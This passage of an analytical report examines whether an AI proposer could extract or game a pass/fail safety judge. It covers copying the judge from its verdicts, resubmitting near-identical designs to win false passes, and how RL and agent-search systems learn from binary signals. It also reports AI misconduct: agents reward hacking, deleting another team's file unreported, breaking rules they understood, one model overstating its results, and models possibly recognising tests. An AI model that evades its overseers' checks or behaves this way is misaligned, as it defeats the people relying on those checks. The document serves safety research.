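A proposer with a good copy of the judge can test designs without asking the judge anything. Suppose the judge follows the 100-feature rule, and its suspicious operators cut the proposer off after 2,000 questions. By then the proposer can predict almost every verdict, so the cutoff comes too late to stop it from testing designs.

The copy would also be much faster than the judge. If it can check a million designs a second, it can get through a trillion in less than 12 days, while the judge would take 68,000 years. The proposer now has the weights, so it may not need to try designs one by one. If it also has a formula for how capable each design is, it may be able to calculate the most capable design that passes.

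This is consistent with the 2^k bound. Two thousand verdicts carry at most 2,000 bits, but a simple rule doesn't contain much more than that. Once the proposer has the whole rule, the judge's further verdicts reveal nothing new.

An imperfect copy gives a smaller advantage. Suppose one candidate in a million would pass the real judge, and the copy wrongly passes one bad candidate in a thousand. If the proposer submits only candidates that the copy passes, about one in a thousand of them will be good, so it needs about a thousand questions instead of a million. A cap of 100 questions would still help, because the proposer would have only about a one in ten chance of finding a good design. Without a cap, the proposer could also use each wrong prediction to correct the copy.

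If a proposer uses an imperfect copy of the judge to search hard for the most capable design that passes, it will tend to find designs that the copy has wrongly passed, because a mistaken pass removes a limit on capability. The proposer may think it has found a safe and very capable agent when it has found an error in its copy. Checking with the real judge would reveal the error, but a proposer who has run out of questions or doesn't care about safety might build the agent anyway.

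### How far the comparison holds

A judge like Scientist AI would be much larger than any model in these experiments. If its Predictor had 100 billion 16-bit parameters, the automated proposer would need about 110,000 years to copy them all at one bit per verdict, and the experiments suggest that it would actually take many times longer.

But a proposer such as the chemistry team only needs to predict the judge's verdicts on variants of its own agent. It doesn't need to copy the rest of the judge, which may also cover subjects like medicine and history. If the agent has 20 numerical settings and their risks add up, the team can copy the relevant part of the judge to within 0.1% with about 200 questions. If every pair of settings can also interact, there are another 190 weights to find, which brings the total to about 2,100 questions.

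Such a copy may be accurate only for designs like those the team has already asked about. Ito and colleagues define a good copy as one that agrees with the original on inputs drawn from a particular distribution, and their test inputs were 100,000 samples of random noise. The high agreement in the table therefore doesn't directly show how well the copies would do on real pictures of digits or clothes. Similarly, a copy that predicts verdicts on laboratory agents might fail once the team changes the training method or gives the agent a new tool.

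This is a serious limitation, because a search for more capable agents tends to lead away from familiar designs. The real judge is supposed to be more cautious when uncertain, so it might reject many unfamiliar designs that the copy would pass. The copy is probably more useful for tuning a known kind of agent than for inventing a new one.

The owners of the networks in these experiments also didn't try to vet the questions. Ito and colleagues assume an attacker can submit any numbers as a picture, with very high precision. Billions of meaningless pictures that differ only slightly would be easy to notice. A judge of AI agents could accept only complete, working designs, and most parts of a program can't change by a tiny amount anyway.

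Vetting would be harder if the proposer needed only a few hundred questions about sensible designs. An honest engineer who wants to know how far ahead an agent can safely plan would ask the same questions as someone copying the judge, so the operators couldn't tell them apart from the questions alone.

The targets in these experiments mostly stayed the same while researchers queried them. Updating a judge would make an old copy less accurate, but the changes in the judge's answers could also reveal information. Saleem and colleagues describe an earlier attack on beacons in which the attacker knows when somebody joined the database and compares the answers from before and after that date. Answers that changed from no to yes point to variants the new member carries. Similarly, a proposer could resubmit old designs after an update, see which verdicts had changed, and correct its copy of the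 judge.

Prior knowledge could matter more than any of these differences. Knowing how common each variant was reduced the number of questions needed to identify a beacon member from 36 to three. A leading AI company could train its own model to predict whether agents are safe, using much of the same public data as the judge, and ask the judge only about agents it expected its model to misjudge. It would need far fewer verdicts than someone starting from nothing, although most of the resulting copy would be the company's own work.

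## What AI systems have been built or trained from pass-or-fail signals

The attacks on databases and classifiers recovered things that already existed. AI companies also use right-or-wrong feedback to make models better at mathematics and programming, which is closer to what a proposer would want from a judge.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it try things and making it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that learned to reason this way without any worked examples from people. It practised on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and a program checked whether each final answer was right. The model got a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning and its answer between the correct markers, but no reward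 for the quality of the reasoning.

In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. Its answers also became much longer and began to include alternative approaches and checks of its own work.

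A right-or-wrong reward becomes more useful when the training compares attempts at the same problem. If r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the method changes the probability of attempt i in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the 16 rewards differ. If eight attempts are right, each right one gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is right, it gets about +3.9 and the others get about −0.26 each, so a rare success has a much larger effect than a common one.

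If all 16 attempts fail, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from them. This happens often on hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by also training models on a teacher's worked solutions, which gave them information that verdicts on their own failed attempts couldn't. In each of three rounds, the researchers picked ten problems that a model could solve only after many tries and ten that it couldn't solve in 256 tries. They trained the model on worked solutions to these 20 problems and then went back to right-or-wrong rewards. On average, the share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points, while with ordinary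 reinforcement learning it fell by half a point.

### How many bits an attempt can teach

Each attempt may contain thousands of words of reasoning, but the model gets only one verdict on it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates how much a model can learn from such training. The company trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the verdicts supplied at most 320,000 bits. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, the model is about 400,000 times that size.

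If training supplies so little information, a small change to the model should be enough to store it. Thinking Machines tested this by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on with 3 million parameters. The model learned just as well as when training could change all 8 billion parameters. This result fits the estimate but is only a loose test of it, since 3 million parameters can hold far more than 320,000 bits.

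By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero received about 5.3 million bits, roughly two-thirds of a megabyte, from its right-or-wrong rewards. The formatting reward could have added at most one more bit per attempt, but it provides very little information once nearly every answer has the right format.

One bit per attempt is an upper limit. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the average information per verdict is at most

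$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

For a run of a million attempts, this gives the following limits.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Most information from a million verdicts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000,000 bits |
| 10% | 469,000 bits |
| 1% | 81,000 bits |
| 0.1% | 11,000 bits |

The largest of these is only 125 kilobytes (one million yes-or-no verdicts), about as much as 20,000 words of plain text. The automated proposer could collect that many verdicts in 25 nights and match DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million in 133 nights.

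Learning from text supplies much more information than learning from pass-or-fail signals. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about three bits of storage for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. If the model fills that storage, 10,000 tokens of text could teach it about 30,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail attempt of the same length would teach it one bit. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) considers why pass-or-fail training works despite this difference.

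Some researchers think the one-bit figure is misleading, and *sft v rl* (2025) collects several of their objections. Rishabh Agarwal argues that a verdict confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than one confirming a solution that turns up every tenth time. The rare success carries about 20 bits and the common one about 3.3, but the average still can't exceed one bit per attempt, because a success that rare almost never happens. Susan Zhang objects that rewards for intermediate steps can supply much more, and that the limit applies only when the reward is a single verdict at the end, which is what a pass-or-fail judge gives.

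The number of bits a model receives doesn't determine how much it improves. A few bits can make a large difference to a model that already has most of the abilities it needs, just as one verdict can be enough for a team choosing between two finished designs. How much DeepSeek's model gained from millions of verdicts therefore depends on what it could do before.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

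Researchers often test this by giving the original model many more tries. If it solves a problem at least once in, say, 256 attempts, it already had the ability in some form, and training only made that ability more reliable.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models trained from pass-or-fail signals with the original models. The trained models did better on a single try, but the originals solved more problems when both had hundreds of tries. The originals could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could.

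Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 publicly released models with the models they were trained from, all of which could already reason at length. Much of the apparent gain came from finishing before the limit on answer length. In one comparison, on problems where the trained models did better under a tight limit, they scored 68% and the original models scored 44%. With a limit 16 times as long, the original models scored 80%. Where the original models already had enough room to finish, the gain came mostly from more consistently solving problems they could already sometimes solve. Problems that only the trained models could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points, although Yang identified those problems using only eight tries each.

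In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced a model's gain from training to particular words. Training had raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens. This affected about 4% of the text and raised accuracy to 18.4%, 90% of the full gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%. The other changes are harder to exploit, because finding them requires running the trained model at every step.

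There is also good evidence on the other side. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes a model trained from scratch on a puzzle with known rules, so that every step it took could be checked. The model had to reduce a string of letters to a single letter, using rules such as "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". The reward was 1 if the model wrote its steps in the proper form and ended on the right letter, and 0 otherwise.

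The harder puzzles took more steps to solve the ordinary way than the length limit allowed, so the model could solve them only with shortcuts it had never seen. It discovered many, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest groups of puzzles, the original model failed in all 1,024 tries at each puzzle, while the trained model could solve such puzzles within 16 tries. The training worked partly because 60% of the practice puzzles were short enough to solve the ordinary way, so the model earned some rewards from the start.

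Learning from failures as well as successes helped in this experiment. A simpler method that copied only successful attempts improved faster at first but then stalled. It also copied invalid steps that happened to appear in those attempts, whereas reinforcement learning discouraged steps that were more common in failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning when they trained an ordinary language model to simplify logic circuits.

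*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how a model can gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at small steps it can already do. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will get all 20 right about once in a million tries. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem on 36% of tries.

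*AuXSpec* (November 2026) suggests that this also happens outside artificial puzzles. It trained a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do, and tested it on 300 problems. Within 256 tries, the trained model solved 33 problems that the original model didn't, and the original model solved one that the trained model didn't. This difference is much larger than the ones Yue and Yang found, although the original model might have solved some of the 33 with more tries.

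These results suggest that right-or-wrong rewards mostly make existing abilities more reliable, and can sometimes combine them into new ones when the model has easier problems to practise on. The distinction may not matter much for a proposer. An agent that would have found a dangerous plan once in a thousand tries is more dangerous if it now finds one every time, even if it has gained no new ability.

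### Searching for programs and agents

The training methods above change a model's parameters. Other systems search for better program code, including the code of AI agents, and a language model usually writes the candidate code.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for programs. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models suggest changes to the code, the evaluator scores each new program, and the system keeps the best correct ones as material for the next round. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists uses of AlphaEvolve, including scheduling work in data centres, simplifying circuits, multiplying matrices and training language models more efficiently.

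AlphaEvolve's evaluator scores each program on every measure the user has chosen, such as speed, rather than only passing or failing it. These scores show which of two programs is better even if neither is good enough. Writing a good evaluator can be a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

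The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) searches for better coding agents by having agents rewrite their own code. It starts with one agent, tests each new version on programming tasks, and adds the version to an archive if it still works as a coding agent. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, so an unpromising version can still lead to a good one. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software repair tasks, compared with 20% for the first agent.

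Blind filtering of 80 candidates would provide only about six bits of information, so most of the new design must have come from the language model that wrote the changes. But each agent also got a score, the share of tasks it solved, which summarises many pass-or-fail results. A score out of 200 tasks can carry up to 7.6 bits. If all 80 agents tried 200 tasks, the search would have about 16,000 pass-or-fail results, compared with 80 from a judge that returned one verdict per design.

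Later systems allow more of the process to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools while it works on a task. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set fixed rules for choosing which agents to modify. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the newer Hyperagents system can also edit the procedure it uses to make modifications.

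Several systems combine a pass-or-fail check with a score. In *AlphaResearch* (2025), one part of the evaluator checks that a program obeys the rules of the problem, and another measures how good its result is. The system packed 26 circles into a square with radii totaling 2.636, slightly above the human record of 2.634. On another geometry problem, it fell just short of the human record.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) uses a similar rule to train coding agents. If an agent adds all 12 features that a task requires but breaks one of 100 things that used to work, its reward is zero. If it breaks nothing, its reward depends on how many of the features it added.

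A search that asks the judge about one design at a time works the same way, with the judge's verdict as the check and the proposer's own tests as the score. It needs far fewer bits from the judge than a search that relies on verdicts alone.

Agents can sometimes improve without detailed scores. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) trained agents to work through a computer's command line and found that good preparation mattered more than detailed feedback. Agents that had first learned from a varied set of examples improved with either pass-or-fail or partial rewards. Agents that went straight to reinforcement learning had the worst results.

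Mathematical proof comes closer to a pure pass-or-fail signal, because a proof checker either accepts a proof or doesn't. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though some took far longer than the contest allows.

### How well AI invents training methods

An automated proposer that designs AI agents would also have to come up with good training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of this by the research group Epoch AI. Two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on. They had to match the gain that human researchers had achieved with a new training technique, which neither model had seen.

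GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain humans achieved, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. The figure rises to 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed down training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, contrary to the model's claim. Both models got plenty of feedback from their experiments, including numerical scores, so their results were not limited by a lack of information.

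Both models also repeatedly ran nearly identical experiments, which can make a useless method look better by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Exact reruns wouldn't work on Scientist AI, but a proposer could submit slightly different versions of a bad design until the judge passed one by mistake.

Newer models that already knew the human technique did better but didn't fully match it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. This matters for a readout or a search because even a good design is useless to a proposer that can't build it.

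The newest test, described in *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), is broader, with 45 tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or designing a model's structure. An agent starts with a working method, can check its progress any number of times, and is then scored on a hidden test. The score is the percentage of the gap between the starting method's result and a perfect result that the agent closes. For example, if the starting method solves 11% of problems and the agent's method solves 74%, the agent scores 71%.

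The best of the 13 models, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, up from 24.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which was released about a month earlier. On tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%. These figures aren't comparable with Epoch AI's, because a perfect result may be impossible here, whereas people had already achieved the gain in Epoch AI's test.

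AI does better when the target is narrow and easy to measure. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* gives the example of TTT-Discover, a system that produced a piece of graphics-chip code that runs over 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task said the system took a similar approach to the best humans but executed it better. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) likewise identifies the quality of feedback as a central constraint on systems that improve themselves.

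AI can also speed up design work without doing all of it. METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and thinks that help from AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). According to the *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The most capable proposer today is therefore probably a team of experts with AI help, which could make better use of a judge's verdicts than either model in Epoch AI's test.

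### Performance signals and safety verdicts

Nearly all the signals in these experiments measure performance, such as whether an answer is right or how fast a program runs. The experiments show how much a system can learn from brief feedback, but it might learn something quite different from safety verdicts.

The nearest exception is a later stage in the training of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe", trained a neural network to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and used its ratings as one of several rewards. But the network rated individual answers rather than designs for whole agents. And because the other rewards were for being helpful and solving problems, the model's overall gains don't show what it learned from the safety ratings.

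A safety verdict is also harder to get right than a mark on a mathematics problem, because a judge has to predict what an agent would do, while a program can simply compare a number with the correct answer. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because models tend to find and exploit the judges' mistakes during long training. For the same reason, it used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 steps of its final training stage. Researchers have also found that a model allowed to practise against a safety screen can learn to get harmful material past it.

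A Scientist AI judge would be a neural network too, so a proposer trained on millions of its verdicts might learn to find the judge's errors instead of how to design safe agents. Unlike with a mathematics problem, an agent can pass a safety check by doing nothing, so the verdicts would make agents more capable only if safe designs also tended to be capable or the proposer rewarded capability separately.

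## Whether selecting designs that pass safety checks also selects capable ones

A program that does nothing passes almost any safety check. A proposer who chose designs only by the judge's verdicts could therefore end up with such a program, or with an agent too limited to be useful.

The chemistry team's design passed only when the team cut the planning period from a month to a day, which probably made the agent worse at running a laboratory. Comparison questions would push the team further toward less capable designs. An agent is usually safer without web access, email, a bank account or a robot arm, so if the team always kept the safer of two variants, it would remove one tool after another.

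This happens because an agent can be harmless through weakness as well as through good behaviour. For a judge that estimates the chance of serious harm,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{able to cause it}) \times P(\text{causes it} \mid \text{able})$$

Suppose an agent passes if its chance of causing serious harm is below 1 in 1,000. An agent with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being able to cause such harm passes even if it would certainly do so whenever it could. An agent with a 50% chance of being able to passes only if its chance of causing the harm when able is below 1 in 500. Making an agent weak is usually much easier than making a strong one behave that well.

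Doing nothing isn't always safe, though. If the chemistry agent controls the cooling of a reactor, a version that ignores a rising temperature could start a fire, and the judge should fail it. So the objection about inert designs is weaker for agents that people rely on.

### Why safer designs might be more capable

Some checks are hard for a working agent to pass unless it is competent. An agent that runs a laboratory for a month without storing two reactive chemicals together has to know which chemicals react. If someone tells the agent to get rid of the old solvent by Friday, it has to understand that they don't want the solvent poured down the drain. Both are safety checks, but an agent passes them by understanding instructions and foreseeing consequences, which are also useful for ordinary work.

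Teams also choose what to submit. The chemistry team wouldn't use a question on a program that does nothing, so the judge mostly reviews designs that somebody hopes will be useful. The question is then whether safety and capability are positively correlated among those designs.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose we could give every candidate design a safety score and a capability score, and measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate. The correlation r between the scores runs from −1 to 1. If the two scores together follow a normal distribution (the two-dimensional version of the bell curve), a design that is one standard deviation safer than average is, on average, r standard deviations more capable. So if the judge passes only the safest fraction p of the candidates,

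$$\text{mean capability of the designs that pass} = r \times i(p), \qquad i(p) = \frac{\varphi(z_p)}{p}$$

Here z_p is the lowest safety score that passes, φ(z_p) is the height of the bell curve at that score, and i(p) is the average safety score of the designs that pass. Animal and plant breeders use similar arithmetic and call this average the selection intensity.

| Designs that pass | Selection intensity | Mean capability if r = 0.5 | Mean capability if r = −0.3 |
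|---|---|---|---|
| Safest half | 0.80 | +0.40 | −0.24 |
| Safest tenth | 1.75 | +0.88 | −0.53 |
| Safest hundredth | 2.67 | +1.33 | −0.80 |

A design at +1.33 is more capable than about 91% of the candidates, while one at −0.80 is more capable than about 21%. Stricter checks have diminishing returns. At r = 0.5, selecting the safest hundredth instead of the safest tenth requires ten times as many candidates for each pass but adds only 0.45 standard deviations of capability.

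The assumption of normality is most likely to fail among the very safest designs, because they include all the designs that do nothing. Suppose there are ten of these inert designs among 1,000 candidates. If the judge passes the safest tenth of the other 990, 99 working designs pass along with the ten inert ones. If the judge passes only the safest thousandth, about one working design passes along with the same ten inert ones. So a positive correlation between safety and capability among ordinary designs doesn't guarantee that an extremely cautious judge will pass capable ones.

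The correlation also depends on how the team decides what to submit. Suppose safety and capability are unrelated among all the team's ideas, and the team submits the half with the highest sum of safety and capability scores. Among the submitted designs, r is then about −0.47, because a design that is poor on one score was submitted only if it was good on the other. Anyone who studied only the submissions would wrongly conclude that the team's safer ideas tend to be less capable.

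### Adding the proposer's own tests

A proposer that wants a capable agent can run its own capability tests, so it doesn't need a positive correlation between safety and capability. Suppose it has 10,000 candidates, the judge would pass only the safest 100, and the proposer's capability test is accurate. The proposer submits the candidates one at a time, from most to least capable, until one passes.

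| Correlation r | Average design that would pass | Most capable design that would pass | Typical number of verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.3 | +3.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | +2.5 | 70 |
| −0.3 | −0.8 | +1.6 | 600 |

Even at r = −0.3, where the average passing design is much less capable than the average candidate, the proposer finds one that is both among the safest 1% and more capable than about 95% of candidates. The 600 verdicts would take the automated proposer nine minutes. A judge that answers only questions about safety can therefore guide a search for agents that are both safe and capable. Systems that improve agents over many rounds could repeat this procedure, starting each round from the best design that passed in the previous round.

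But the judge doesn't improve the proposer's best design. Without the judge, the most capable of the 10,000 candidates would be at about +3.9, which is higher than any figure in the table. A proposer who doesn't care about safety and can test capability would do better to ignore the verdicts. The verdicts would help a proposer who doesn't care about safety only if capability were hard to measure, for example because an agent's usefulness became clear only after months of work. Then, if r were positive, a strict safety pass would also be a rough test of capability.

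Very strict selection also favours designs that the judge has wrongly passed.

### Measured correlations

How strongly safety correlates with capability depends on what "safety" means. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared the safety scores of dozens of language models with their general capability. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and measured capability by the weighted combination of scores that differed most between models. For the 26 chat models, this combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark scores. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability, after arranging every safety score so that higher meant safer.

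| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer American stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks people have written to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
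| MACHIAVELLI | Commits fewer ethical violations in text adventure games | −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Knows less that is useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, two ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA look very much like capability tests too. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability. They warn that this allows "safetywashing", in which a company presents a more capable model as a safer one.

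These are rank correlations, but for normally distributed scores they differ from r by less than 0.02. Selecting the top tenth of models on ETHICS would raise average capability by about 1.4 standard deviations, and selecting the top tenth on the biology part of WMDP would lower it by about 1.5.

WMDP is a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and a model scores as safer by knowing fewer answers. A model that guessed at random would look very safe, just as an inert design would pass safety checks. A judge that predicts serious harm would probably resemble WMDP more than ETHICS, because lacking dangerous abilities stops an agent from causing harm and knowing right from wrong doesn't. If so, selecting designs only by that judge's verdicts would tend to make them less capable.

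Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of how a model is inclined to behave may not. They also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, because small changes to a test can change the result completely. One example is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right on 70% of the questions where it claims 70% confidence is well calibrated, even if it doesn't know much. They found that calibration error, measured directly, had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, but the Brier score, another common measure, had a correlation of 0.96 because it also improves when a model gets more answers right.

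BBQ, a test of social bias, shows the same thing. On questions with too little information to answer, models that avoided stereotypes tended to be slightly less capable (correlation −0.37). On versions that included the missing information, the correlation between score and capability was 0.77, because those versions mostly test reading comprehension. So depending on how the judge's operators word them, one safety question about an agent design could push a search toward more capable designs and another toward less capable ones.

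With only 26 models, the weaker correlations are uncertain. A measured correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to +0.1. The models are also very old, and few of the tests involved agents taking actions.

A bigger difficulty in applying these figures to a proposer is that Ren and colleagues compared models from many companies, while the chemistry team compares variants of one agent. The companies with the best models may also spend the most on safety, which would raise r. Among variants of one agent, a longer planning period probably increases both capability and danger, which would lower r. Both correlations can be real at once, but only the one among the team's own candidates predicts what its search will find.

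### Recent measurements on agents

Newer evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to look successful instead of doing the job. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

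Cheating rates varied widely between models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, while the rates for four models with publicly available weights ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. Newer models generally cheated less, which suggests that cheating tends to fall as models get stronger. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and the rates for Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%.

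But that pattern disappears among the strongest models. The capability scores below are from the testing company Artificial Analysis, as reported in 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026).

| Model | Capability score | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 8.0–19.5% (range for Gemini 4 models) |
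| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 1.1% |

The correlation between these five models' rankings by capability and by how rarely they cheated is about −0.05, practically zero. Five models are too few to show much, and the cheating rates are imprecise (for Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%). But correlations usually shrink when we look only at the top of a range, and a leading AI company would be searching among designs at the top.

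The developer seems to matter more than capability. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated less than three models that are more capable. Faisal notes that the order changes for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to it.

Like other safety checks, Gray Swan's cheating measure would favor an agent that did nothing, because it would cheat in 0% of runs and beat every model on the list. A company selecting agents on this measure would also have to check that they finished the work.

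AISI found models cheating in its own tests of what they can do. It counted a model as cheating if the model went beyond the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. AISI didn't prompt any model to cheat. Another AI model checked each model's reasoning and actions for violations. It may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher than AISI's figures.

Every leading model that AISI tested on cybersecurity tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions but then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. Both models broke rules they understood well enough to pass a knowledge test like ETHICS.

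AISI also warns that cheating could have worse consequences in more capable models even if they cheat at the same rate, because they might find more harmful methods that are harder to detect. In that case, r would be zero if the judge assessed how often an agent cheats, and negative if it assessed how much damage the agent is likely to do.

### Changing safety without changing capability

A correlation describes what tends to happen when developers select from existing designs. Developers can also change a design to fix a particular problem, sometimes with little effect on anything else.

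SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case of this. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, received early access to several variants of the model in October 2026. The variants shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. One of SecureBio's tests asks for help with evading screening, and an early variant without the separate filters that normally surround the model rarely refused. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. (All the variants with full safeguards had refused throughout.)

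This is much like the chemistry team's procedure of failing, making a change and passing, except that SecureBio also told OpenAI what was wrong. Refusals went from rare to complete in about a week. If safety fixes like this don't affect a model's other abilities, a proposer can work on capability and safety separately, and the correlation between them hardly limits the search.

Jailbreak resistance may be another example. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were somewhat easier to trick into giving harmful answers. Gray Swan's newer tests found the opposite pattern between two models. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3% against the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. However, OpenAI had found that both models resisted jailbreaks less well than before and adjusted what they refuse, according to the system card passages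 quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These results may owe more to that adjustment than to the models' greater capability.

### Three readings of a pass

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8% of Gray Swan's runs, and there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have little tendency to cheat. It may be so good at the tasks that it rarely needs to cheat, in which case it might do so more on harder ones. Or it may have recognised that it was being tested and avoided cheating for that reason.

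Some evidence supports the last possibility. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The two models performed about equally well on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores are a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, so a model that merely matches its predecessor's score may be less safe. He also says that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in writing.

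In an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI says that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that people should consider the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that some of the behaviour OpenAI presented as better aligned may be a warning sign.

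None of this proves that GPT-6.2 Astra passed Gray Swan's test by recognising that it was a test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so models shouldn't have seen them in training. But a model can still detect that an unfamiliar situation looks artificial.

Selecting designs by their safety scores can raise real safety, general competence and skill at recognising tests all at once. Suppose the score depends equally on all three, and that they are unrelated to one another. Each then has a correlation of 0.58 with the score, and keeping the top 1% of designs raises each by about 1.5 standard deviations. The selected designs are safer than average, but also better at hiding unsafe behaviour. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell how much of the improvement came from real safety.

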